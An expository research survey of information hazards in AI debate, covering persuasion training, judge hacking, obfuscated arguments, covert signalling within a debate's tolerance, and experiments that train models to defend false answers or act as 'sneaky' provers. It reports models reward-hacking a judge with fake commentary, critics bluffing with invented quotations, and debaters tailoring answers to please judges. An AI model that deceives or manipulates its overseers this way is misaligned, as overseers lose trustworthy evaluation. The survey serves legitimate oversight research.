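# Information hazards from training and running AI debate systems

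## What AI debate is and what counts as an information hazard

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue about a question before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute have since developed it. Most of that work is about whether debate leads judges to true answers. Far fewer people have asked whether building good debaters, running their debates or publishing the research could spread dangerous skills or knowledge.

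### The problem debate addresses

Developers steer models largely with feedback. A person rates outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This needs raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how much they strain that ability. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They cannot perform others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can recognise when a machine does them well. In the hardest cases, people cannot judge an output even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Scalable oversight refers to methods that would let people or weaker models supervise such systems.

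One remedy is to have a second model point out the flaws, but its criticism may also be wrong in a way the person cannot see, and so may the reply to that criticism. Irving and colleagues extend this exchange into a debate, in which the two sides keep attacking each other's points until the judge has enough information to decide.

### The game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question, *q*.
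2. Each states an answer, *a*₀ and *a*₁. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one side's win is the other's loss, so each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Their hope for debate depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

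"AI safety via debate" uses the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped reading there would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. If Alice abandons Alaska partway through and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

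A debate can be short because it follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments. If both players are strong, the outcome on that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is better from one game between them.

Irving and colleagues make this more precise by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, *H* can answer questions in the complexity class P. If one model supplies a supporting argument *x* for *H* to check, the two can answer questions in NP, which have the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), or "there is an *x* that *H* accepts". Adding an opponent who replies with *y* changes the form to ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), so Alice wins if she has an *x* that *H* accepts whatever the reply.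 If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

Counting the primes up to a large number *x* shows how the judge can settle a question without working through all of it. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge tests. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether one number is prime, and sees almost none of the list. Irving and colleagues describe these arguments only as analogies and do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

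Both debaters can be copies of the same network. In this setup, called self-play, each debater's opponent improves at the same rate, so neither becomes strong enough to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues would train another model to predict human verdicts and let it decide most of the debates. Humans would therefore never read most of the transcripts (the written records of debates), although Irving and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

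In their proposal, each debater chooses the answer it defends, which is called open debate here. In assigned debate, the experimenter tells each side what to argue. Researchers often compare either kind with consultancy, where one model argues for one answer and has no opponent. The 2018 experiment used assigned debate. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One had to claim the right label and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels, and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from debaters that had committed to their labels in advance.

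### What is left after training

Debate is primarily a training method. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the process can stop after the second step, in which the model states its answer, so nobody needs to run a debate. The user of such a model might never see a transcript, and the only trace of the training debates would be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

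*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of deployment. It outlines the argument a developer might one day make that a research agent inside an AI company is safe. The agent keeps training while it works, and its answers and actions all become subjects for debate, so transcripts accumulate for as long as it runs. The arrangement is hypothetical, and Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong safety argument of this kind is possible yet. But the kind of deployment affects which precautions are needed. Developers have to guard the weights if they worry about what a model has learned, and also an archive of transcripts if they worry about what the debaters wrote.

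### Information hazards and dual-use research

An information hazard is usually defined as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it (Bostrom, 2011, *Information Hazards*). Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be enough to guide a developer with the right preparation. Even a demonstration that something is possible can encourage others to try it.

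In an attention hazard, which is less obvious, the facts are already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to them. Bostrom argues that an adversary must search through countless ways of doing damage, and that anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. People who discuss their own worst vulnerabilities in order to defend them may do this. Bostrom does not discuss debate, but a good debater similarly wins by picking, out of everything relevant, the one point that decides the question.

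He excludes harm from false information, and does not estimate how common or serious information hazards are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. He thinks the best response in many cases is to ignore the hazard.

Dual-use research is a broader idea. The University of California's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* applies the term to legitimate scientific work whose results can serve both good and harmful purposes. Research on debate qualifies, but it falls outside the narrower official US category of "dual use research of concern". The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, limits that category to the life sciences. An executive order of May 5, 2025 directed the government to revise or replace the current version of that policy.

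### Four routes to harm

Comparing the debate game with these definitions suggests four ways it could create an information hazard. This grouping is an inference from the game's rules, and the evidence varies widely among the four.

Debate training rewards whichever debater convinces the judge, so it may teach models to be dangerously persuasive. Irving and colleagues raised this concern in a section titled "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" Skill at persuasion fits Bostrom's definition of an information hazard only loosely, because it is not a piece of true information. It fits better under what he calls a development hazard, the risk that progress in some field produces capabilities with bad consequences.

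Answers and transcripts may contain dangerous knowledge. In the vacation debate, the judge learns how long an expedited passport takes because Bob needed that fact to win, though neither opening answer contained it. In a debate about weapons or computer intrusion, the need to win could lead debaters to reveal details that a bare answer would have left out. This could happen even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) concludes from a mathematical model that a debater can give the judge a correct verdict and still choose its statements so that the transcript conveys things the task didn't require.

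A debater may also manipulate the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses "judge hacking" to mean a model learning to exploit the prior beliefs and biases of the people who judge it. Irving and colleagues considered an extreme form, in which a system talks a person into doing something dangerous. They proposed keeping statements short, so that such an attempt would take many turns and the opponent could win by exposing it. Bostrom's definition excludes false information, so lying to the judge creates no information hazard in his sense, but misleading the judge with carefully selected truths may well create one.

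Finally, researchers publish papers that can spread a training method and datasets that can spread the transcripts, and some groups release their models' weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, regard open release of weights as the form of deployment most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, since anyone who has the weights can undo the safety training.

### Misalignment and misuse

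Whether debate helps against these dangers depends largely on who has the bad intentions. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend, and misuse as a user deliberately instructing the system to cause harm. The categories can overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it. Their plan uses debate-style methods, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge, to address misalignment. For misuse, they list training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, limiting access and securing the model weights. Buhl and colleagues make a similar division. Their argument covers harm that a system causes on its own initiative, and they rely on logging and monitoring conversations to prevent misuse.

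If debate succeeded completely and produced a model that never deceives anyone, the worry about a debater fooling its judge would largely disappear. But the model would still give a correct answer to a user with bad aims who asked a dangerous question. Doing so would be honest under the definition Buhl and colleagues use, which requires only that the answer be correct.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making models more helpful and honest makes them more likely to spread hazardous information. A model that ignores instructions or makes things up is of little use to a criminal, even if nobody has trained it to refuse. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but they think users have kept finding ways around it. Their argument is about training on human feedback and related techniques, not debate, and they call the matter necessarily speculative. But debate also aims to produce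 models that give accurate answers to hard questions, so if the argument holds for those techniques, it probably applies to debate too.

A developer could reduce the conflict by changing what the judge rewards. The five steps allow the judge to consider likely harm as well as truth, and to count that harm against an answer. Irving and colleagues describe a debate over an answer too long to show in full, in which one debater warns of the answer's bad consequences while most of it stays hidden from the judge. But the developer would have to tell the judge to consider harm, and the instruction Irving and colleagues suggested, to favour the most useful true statement, makes no exception for truths that would help someone do harm.

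## What training to win debates teaches a model

A debater wins if the judge believes its statement, whether the statement is true or false. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that a system trained on human judgments may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best, so it could mislead people without anything like an intention to deceive. Debate relies on the opponent to prevent this, because the opponent can win by showing the judge what is wrong with a misleading argument.

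Some invented numbers make the incentive clearer. Suppose an honest argument wins 60% of the time. A misleading argument wins 70% of the time if nobody answers it, but only 20% of the time if the opponent exposes it. If the opponent exposes it with probability *p*, it wins with probability

0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p* = 0.7 − 0.5*p*.

This is greater than 0.6 only when *p* is below 0.2, so misleading the judge is the better strategy only if the opponent catches fewer than one misleading argument in five. Consultancy has no opponent, so *p* is zero and misleading the judge is always the better strategy.

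The break-even point also depends on the judge. Suppose a misleading argument still wins half the time after the opponent has exposed it. Its overall chance of winning is then 0.7 − 0.2*p*, and misleading is the better strategy unless the opponent catches at least half of these arguments. So debate training can go wrong either because the opponent misses the flaw or because the judge gives it too little weight once the opponent has pointed it out.

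### The worries and replies of 2018

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though they say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own).

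Irving and colleagues' own evidence from human players was informal. Two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was before a judge who couldn't see it. Each could reveal one pixel. In one illustration, the honest player points to the cat's green eye, and the liar calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would continue above and below the spot, and the liar runs out of explanations that fit the surrounding pixels. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once people knew how to play. A year later, Irving and Askell were more cautious about the game, partly because some of what makes lying hard for people might not apply to machines. A judge can ask both players to list details quickly, which is easy for an honest person and hard for a human liar but might be easy for a lying machine.

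Section 5.10 of the 2018 paper addresses the worry about training models to be convincing. Irving and colleagues admit it isn't intuitively obvious that such training is safe. But they argue that an obvious fix, rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, would make things worse, because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies and nobody has a definition of honesty to check them against. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns reward, already produces systems that fool their reward functions.

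Neither reply shows that debate is safe. The point about collusion explains why the game has to be adversarial. The comparison with ordinary training shows only that debate may be no worse than training on human or AI approval, which is still useful to know if developers are going to do that anyway.

There is a better argument for open debate, where nobody has to defend a false answer. But a debater may still choose a false answer if the judge already believes it.

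Debaters that learn to be honest in training could also stop being honest as training continues. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, they forget how to catch lies because there are none to catch, and one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. In the invented example, *p* has dropped below 0.2 through lack of practice. Developers can train the model against older versions of itself, but this is not guaranteed to prevent the cycle.

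To guard against a system that manipulates the judge, Irving and colleagues rely on short statements and on an opponent that wins by warning the judge (section 5.8). They add that early successful manipulation might be visible, for instance if one debater suddenly starts winning whenever it speaks first. They concede that this would not help if the first successful manipulation also let the system escape control. They also worry that debate might be safe only because the debaters stay honest throughout training, and not because the game corrects a debater that suddenly turns on the judge. In that case, a large enough lapse in honesty could go uncorrected.

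Warning the judge also works only if the judge can still weigh the warning after reading the manipulative statement. That seems reasonable to expect when the manipulation is crude, but much less certain when it is skillful.

### Winning lies and weak judges

The handwritten-digit experiment in the 2018 paper shows how a judge performs when a search program looks for its mistakes. The debaters' moves came from this program rather than from trained models. At every move, it tried 10,000 possible continuations with full access to the judge, so it played close to the best game available against that judge. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. Debate helped less when the liar didn't have to name a false label in advance and could adapt its story during the game, with accuracy at 59.7% for four pixels and 74.4% for six.

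In debates, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes when it saw random pixels were scattered across the digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels containing ink. Under that rule, an honest debater could not rule out an 8 by showing a blank spot where the 8 would have a stroke.

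That explanation is probably right, and changing the rules would probably remove this particular weakness. But the search found a weakness without the debaters having a list of them to start from, so a collection of winning lies can reveal a judge's blind spots. This is harmless when the judge is a digit classifier. If the judges were people, the same kind of record would show which false arguments work on people, and it would be a by-product of a process that raised accuracy overall.

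The quality of the judge may determine whether training leads mostly to truth or to such weak spots. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A good judge can follow arguments they could not have invented, and drop a bias when somebody points it out. A judge who enjoys having a bias confirmed rewards debaters for confirming it, and the best debater against such a judge "might be quite malicious". This picture implies a threshold of judge ability above which debate works and below which it fails. Irving and Askell call the threshold only an intuition, and allow that the region in between might be very large, or that the threshold might differ so much between questions that even strong judges often fall short.

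In one informal debate on theoretical computer science, a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. A second debate fixed the problem by letting a judge ask questions. Giving debaters more information about the judge helped in this case, but the same information would also be useful to a liar.

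Recent results with AI judges are mixed, and a simple threshold in the judges' accuracy before the debate does not explain them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measures each judge's belief before the debate, so it can count both the wrong judgments that debate corrects and the right ones that it reverses. In one condition, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same level, 85.26%, and fell to 78.95%, although the fall was not statistically significant (*p* = .068).

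### Whether false answers become more convincing too

An experiment may find that better debaters lead to better verdicts, but this does not show that the debaters improved only at defending the truth. Both sides may have become more persuasive, with the honest side gaining slightly more. For assessing dangerous persuasion, whether the dishonest side also improved matters more than the accuracy of the verdicts.

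The best-known early result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which the debaters, but not the judge, could read a short story. The experimenters made the debaters more persuasive by optimising what they said while the models ran, without retraining them. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), debate beat consultancy by a margin that grew with the debaters' skill, though the trend was unclear for the strongest models, at the level of GPT-4.

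The results were worse in consultancy, where the model argues without an opponent. The judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If those consultants defended a wrong answer in half of their sessions, as is usual in this design, the judge must have accepted at least 80% of the wrong answers, even if it accepted every right one.

Arnesen and colleagues went further and trained the debaters. They used the same kind of task, with a small open model (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) as debater and a version of GPT-4 Turbo as judge. They first adjusted the judge, because the original agreed 72% of the time with consultants not yet trained to persuade it. The debaters began by imitating transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates, then debated copies of themselves. At each turn the model produced two alternative speeches, the program played out the debate from both, and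 training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side, whether or not that side was correct.

Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. When two copies of the fully trained model debated each other, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often than with two copies of the starting model, so training helped the true side more than the false side. The model may also have become better at defending false answers. The win rate doesn't measure this separately, because each pair of models debated every question twice and swapped answers in between.

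Simple arithmetic gives a clearer answer for the consultants. Let *t* be the share of sessions a consultant wins when its answer is true, and *f* the share it wins when its answer is false. Its win rate is (*t* + *f*)/2, and the judge's accuracy is (*t* + 1 − *f*)/2. Training raised the win rate from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy showed no improvement. If accuracy stayed the same, so did *t* − *f*, which means that both shares rose by about 14 points and the consultants became more convincing by the same amount for false answers as for true ones.

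The two kinds of training also taught different habits. The trained debater quoted the story almost twice as much as before. The trained consultant quoted less, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then tested the models with a different judge, GPT-4o. The debaters' win rates with the two judges were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), while the consultants' were only loosely correlated (0.51). The researchers took this as a sign that debaters had learned to give useful evidence and consultants had learned the quirks of one judge. That is plausible, but a skill that carries over to new judges is also more worrying if someone uses it to mislead.

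Refutation hardly affected the judge's accuracy, which fits poorly with the theory. The judge was just as accurate when neither side could reply to the other, and reached 75% accuracy with two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, against 77% with debate. The benefit came largely from reading both sides together. There is little sign here that the opponent keeps the debater honest by exposing misleading arguments, as in the invented example.

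Two studies from 2025 tested debate on questions where judges already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate, with human judges who held mainstream or sceptical views and AI judges that imitated them. Carro, Mester and colleagues, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They repeatedly asked four models, none of them trained to debate, the same questions to find out which side each normally took, and kept the 145 scenarios where the answers were stable.

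When the experimenters described a judge who would disagree with a model's usual view, the model often switched to the side the judge would like. Yet models won more often when they defended their usual view. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a second AI judge, comparing single arguments outside the debate, preferred those that a model had made against its own view and rated them clearer and more relevant.

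These questions have no agreed answers, so the study cannot show whether the debaters became more persuasive when arguing for truths or for falsehoods. The debaters may have done better when sincere because the judge, another AI model, shared their usual moral views and already agreed with them. The judge chose the same side of a given dilemma about 78% to 86% of the time, whoever was arguing.

Two papers from 2026 tested debate in a setting closer to its intended use, as a source of rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model answered programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker judge labelled the answer right or wrong. The judge could see the whole problem, so it did not depend on the debaters for evidence. Debate improved the labels in three of five pairings of models,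 by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and had no effect in the other two.

In the three successful pairings in Elasky and colleagues' study, the judge accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than under consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Of the correct verdicts reviewed, one judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% after a critic had spoken. A judge like that would be easy to exploit, but the study measured only labels and did not train a model to win favourable ones.

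For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting mistakes in how the reward is given, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge gives the reward. In the comparison condition, the model submitted a solution and was rewarded for the judge's approval. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell.

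Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while correctness fell. The model learned to insert remarks written to look like the judge's commentary, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. This supports the 2018 reply that fooling the reward is a problem for ordinary training too. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an automatic answer checker replaced the judge.

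The critic behaved less well. Telling it to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because training rewarded it for making the solver lose. Late in training it rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of problems. When the experimenters weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold and capitals. These tactics easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts, although the solver also started making accusations and writing in capitals.

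Debate made false solutions less persuasive but, with a weak judge, made false criticism more persuasive. Counting the model's correct solutions would miss much of this.

The experiment also comes closest to testing the short statements recommended in 2018. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they left the critic less room to explain subtle errors and did not stop the bluffing. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players. They also mention concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate while the critic kept exploiting the judge with spurious objections.

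A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests why. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when they rewarded it for doing so, but learned only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It could recognise the truth well before it could get the judge to accept it, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its verdicts were noisy. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie assumes that a debater can do both.

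### Lies that the opponent cannot locate

Even a perfectly fair judge cannot help if the opponent never finds the flaw in an argument. In the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument that its opponent has no comparably easy way to refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this problem a major obstacle for earlier theoretical work on debate.

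A 1,000-step proof can reach a false conclusion through a single wrong step, even if every step looks plausible. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but have no idea where the error is. When the judge asks which step is wrong, a guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. With the invented numbers used earlier, *p* is now 0.001, and the misleading argument wins almost 70% of the time.

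The prime-counting game avoids this problem because the honest player can always tell which half of the range has the wrong total. That takes a lot of computation, and the 2018 result about PSPACE assumes that debaters have as much as they need, which real models don't. Self-play isn't an obvious remedy because, although it matches two debaters in general ability, hiding an error may take much less work than finding it, even for the same model.

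Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) with a recursive version of the debate game, played between a prover and an estimator. As Holland and colleagues summarise the result, an honest debater can win with computing resources comparable to those of a dishonest opponent if certain stability assumptions hold. This would restore the balance of effort that the central claim needs. However, the theorem is about an idealised game, and real arguments, such as those about a research plan, may not satisfy its assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a newer protocol, so theorists evidently still consider the problem open.

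The experiments above provide little evidence about this because they used short stories, contest problems and puzzles. Arnesen and colleagues explicitly leave open whether stronger models would find arguments that confuse the judge.

### Freedom that remains after a correct verdict

Even if debaters reliably bring the judge to the right verdict, they can choose what else the transcript conveys. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe with evidence chosen to make the judge also believe that somebody neglected the maintenance, which nobody had asked about.

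The mathematical version uses a debate about a long computation. At each step, one debater reports the probability that the next bit will be a 1. The opponent makes its own estimate and objects if the two differ by more than a set tolerance, which is needed because honest estimates also vary by chance. The reporting debater can send a signal within this tolerance by shifting every estimate slightly up if some hidden hypothesis is true and slightly down if it is false.

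A shift of less than an eighth of the tolerance hardly changes the debater's chance of winning, but it still conveys information. The amount grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of steps, until the record has revealed a substantial part of what there is to know about the hypothesis. If the shift is halved, the debater needs about four times as many steps to convey the same amount.

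Holland and colleagues propose also letting the opponent object to a steady drift across many steps. In their model, a debater wins at most one time in 150 if their shift is large enough for this check to detect, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least three times in five. Smaller shifts require longer checks, which give the judge more work. To cover a shift of an eighth of the tolerance, the check has to span 256 steps.

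Nobody has shown a trained debater doing this. The model also assumes that the debater already has some further aim, such as getting an idea across to the judge. Nothing in the rules of debate would give it that aim, but training that rewards only the verdict would not remove it if the debater kept winning.

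## Models assigned to argue for false answers

In many debate experiments, the experimenters give one debater a false answer and tell it to win. They do this because a debate between two honest debaters would show very little. Irving and colleagues reason that if an honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model that learns to play optimally should become honest. For games between people, such as the cat photograph game, they recommend assigning sides at random, since the players might otherwise both tell the truth out of preference.

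Showing that an honest debater can beat any liar is difficult, because a win over a clumsy liar may show only that the liar was clumsy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns researchers against artificially weakening dishonest debaters, for instance by using only models already trained to be helpful and honest. The most successful lies might then appear only when models are much more capable, and honest debaters would have had no practice in answering them. This is good advice, but it means that a more convincing test of debate needs a more capable deceiver.

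### Prompting, selecting and training

The danger posed by a model that argues for a false answer depends on how the experimenters obtain its arguments. The simplest way is to prompt an existing model to defend the false answer. This doesn't change the model, and anyone else with access to it could write a similar prompt. Experimenters can also ask for several arguments and keep the most convincing one, which doesn't change the model either. Training changes the model's weights, so whatever it learns about misleading a judge stays in it after the experiment ends.

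In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) prompted their debater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write four versions of each argument and had the same model pick the most persuasive. They did not train the debater. When they generated only one version, the judges' accuracy hardly changed. They consider this a mildly bad sign for debate as a training method, because they meant selection to stand in for training. Selection may still have made the lies more convincing, since it may have improved both sides' arguments equally.

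### Consultancy and the skill of the liar

Michael and colleagues studied people as well as models. They recruited 19 participants at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on the debate team. They used difficult questions about science fiction stories, and each question had one true and one false answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, and could question them between turns.

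Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a consultant argued for an assigned answer that was false half the time. They also ran both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, but the judges were always human.

| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy | Consultancy, false answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | 60% |
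| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 87% |

With human debaters, debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), though the researchers designed the consultancy condition only several months into the study. With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference. This may be because dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time (last column). Judges did better when GPT-4 defended a false answer than when it defended a true one (74%), perhaps because they can spot a badly argued lie, whereas an honest consultant can't fully remove their doubts.

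Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it bad at lying. If so, the experiment has the weakness they warn about. It also tested a model from 2023, so it gives little indication of how well current models would do.

The dishonest human consultants often succeeded by leaving out evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, but in 46% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence.

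The consultant is given a false answer half the time because Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent the worst case of training on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), where raters can't tell true answers from false ones. But ordinary models are usually right more than half the time, which affects the comparison with debate.

If the human consultants had true and false answers equally often, the figures in the table imply that judges were right about 88% of the time when the answer was true. Now suppose a consultant is right nine times out of ten and the judges behave as before. Their accuracy would be

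0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85.2%,

which is slightly higher than the 84% for debate. But they would still accept four out of ten false answers. Anyone worried about models that mislead people should care more about that figure than about overall accuracy.

Consultancy also resembles how people already use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

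### "No one is forced to lie"

In section 4.2 of the 2018 paper, "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues point out that debaters choose their own answers, so nobody receives a reward specifically for fooling the judge. In their words, "we are not explicitly training agents for deception". They also suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour when the other debater exposes it.

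This is a fair description of open debate, but not of assigned debate. The handwritten-digit experiment in the same paper was assigned, since one program had to claim a false label. Michael and colleagues also ran assigned debates, as did Arnesen and colleagues, who used self-play to train a model that had to defend each answer in turn. They rewarded the model for successfully defending false answers, and whatever it learned stayed in its weights.

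Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran a test closer to the intended game, with models of varying strength as judges and nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. When debaters and consultants were assigned answers to argue for, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with answering alone, debate helped all but the weakest judge when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. On text questions where debaters and judge had the same information, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and the strongest judge did worse with it.

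Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tested models that argued for the answer they would have given anyway. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to be convinced by a wrong answer as by a right one. In open debate, they were much better at noticing when the debater's chosen answer was wrong, but somewhat worse at recognising when it was right. This supports the 2018 proposal, because rewarding a model's sincere mistakes in training reinforces them, and judges who notice more of those mistakes would reward fewer of them.

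However, the open debate run by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues differed from the 2018 game because the second debater couldn't choose its answer. The first debater, the protagonist, had the answer that the model would normally give, and the second automatically got the opposite. Both debaters were the same model, so the second always argued against the model's own answer. The protagonist was right, and the second debater therefore had to argue for a false answer, in 88% of cases with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. They propose, as future work, a version where both debaters can choose freely, and even choose the same answer.

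These results come from existing assigned debates and consultancies, limited to cases in which the assignment matched the model's own choice. They therefore show how persuasive a model is when it defends an answer it would have chosen, but not how the freedom to choose changes its behaviour.

In the same analysis, judges found wrong answers harder to catch when the consultant would have chosen them than when the experimenters had picked them, which makes forced lying look less important. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder. Models may also argue better for answers they accept, which would fit Carro and colleagues' finding that models won more often when defending their usual view. In either case, a sincere mistake can mislead the judge more than an assigned lie.

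### Training "sneaky" provers

The clearest example of training a model specifically to mislead comes from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI project that aimed to make models write solutions people can check easily. Rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems had eventually made its solutions almost unreadable. The researchers therefore trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct.

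The prompt determined which of two roles the prover played. In the "helpful" role, it received a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that did so. Training went through several rounds.

1. The verifier learned from a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, including those that provers had written in earlier rounds.
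2. The prover then practised both roles against this verifier.
3. The next round began with fresh copies of both models, so that only the collection of solutions carried over.

In each round, the sneaky prover eventually produced wrong solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. This took more training in later rounds because the verifier had become harder to fool. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious errors, while later ones might contain only one small error, such as translating a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation.

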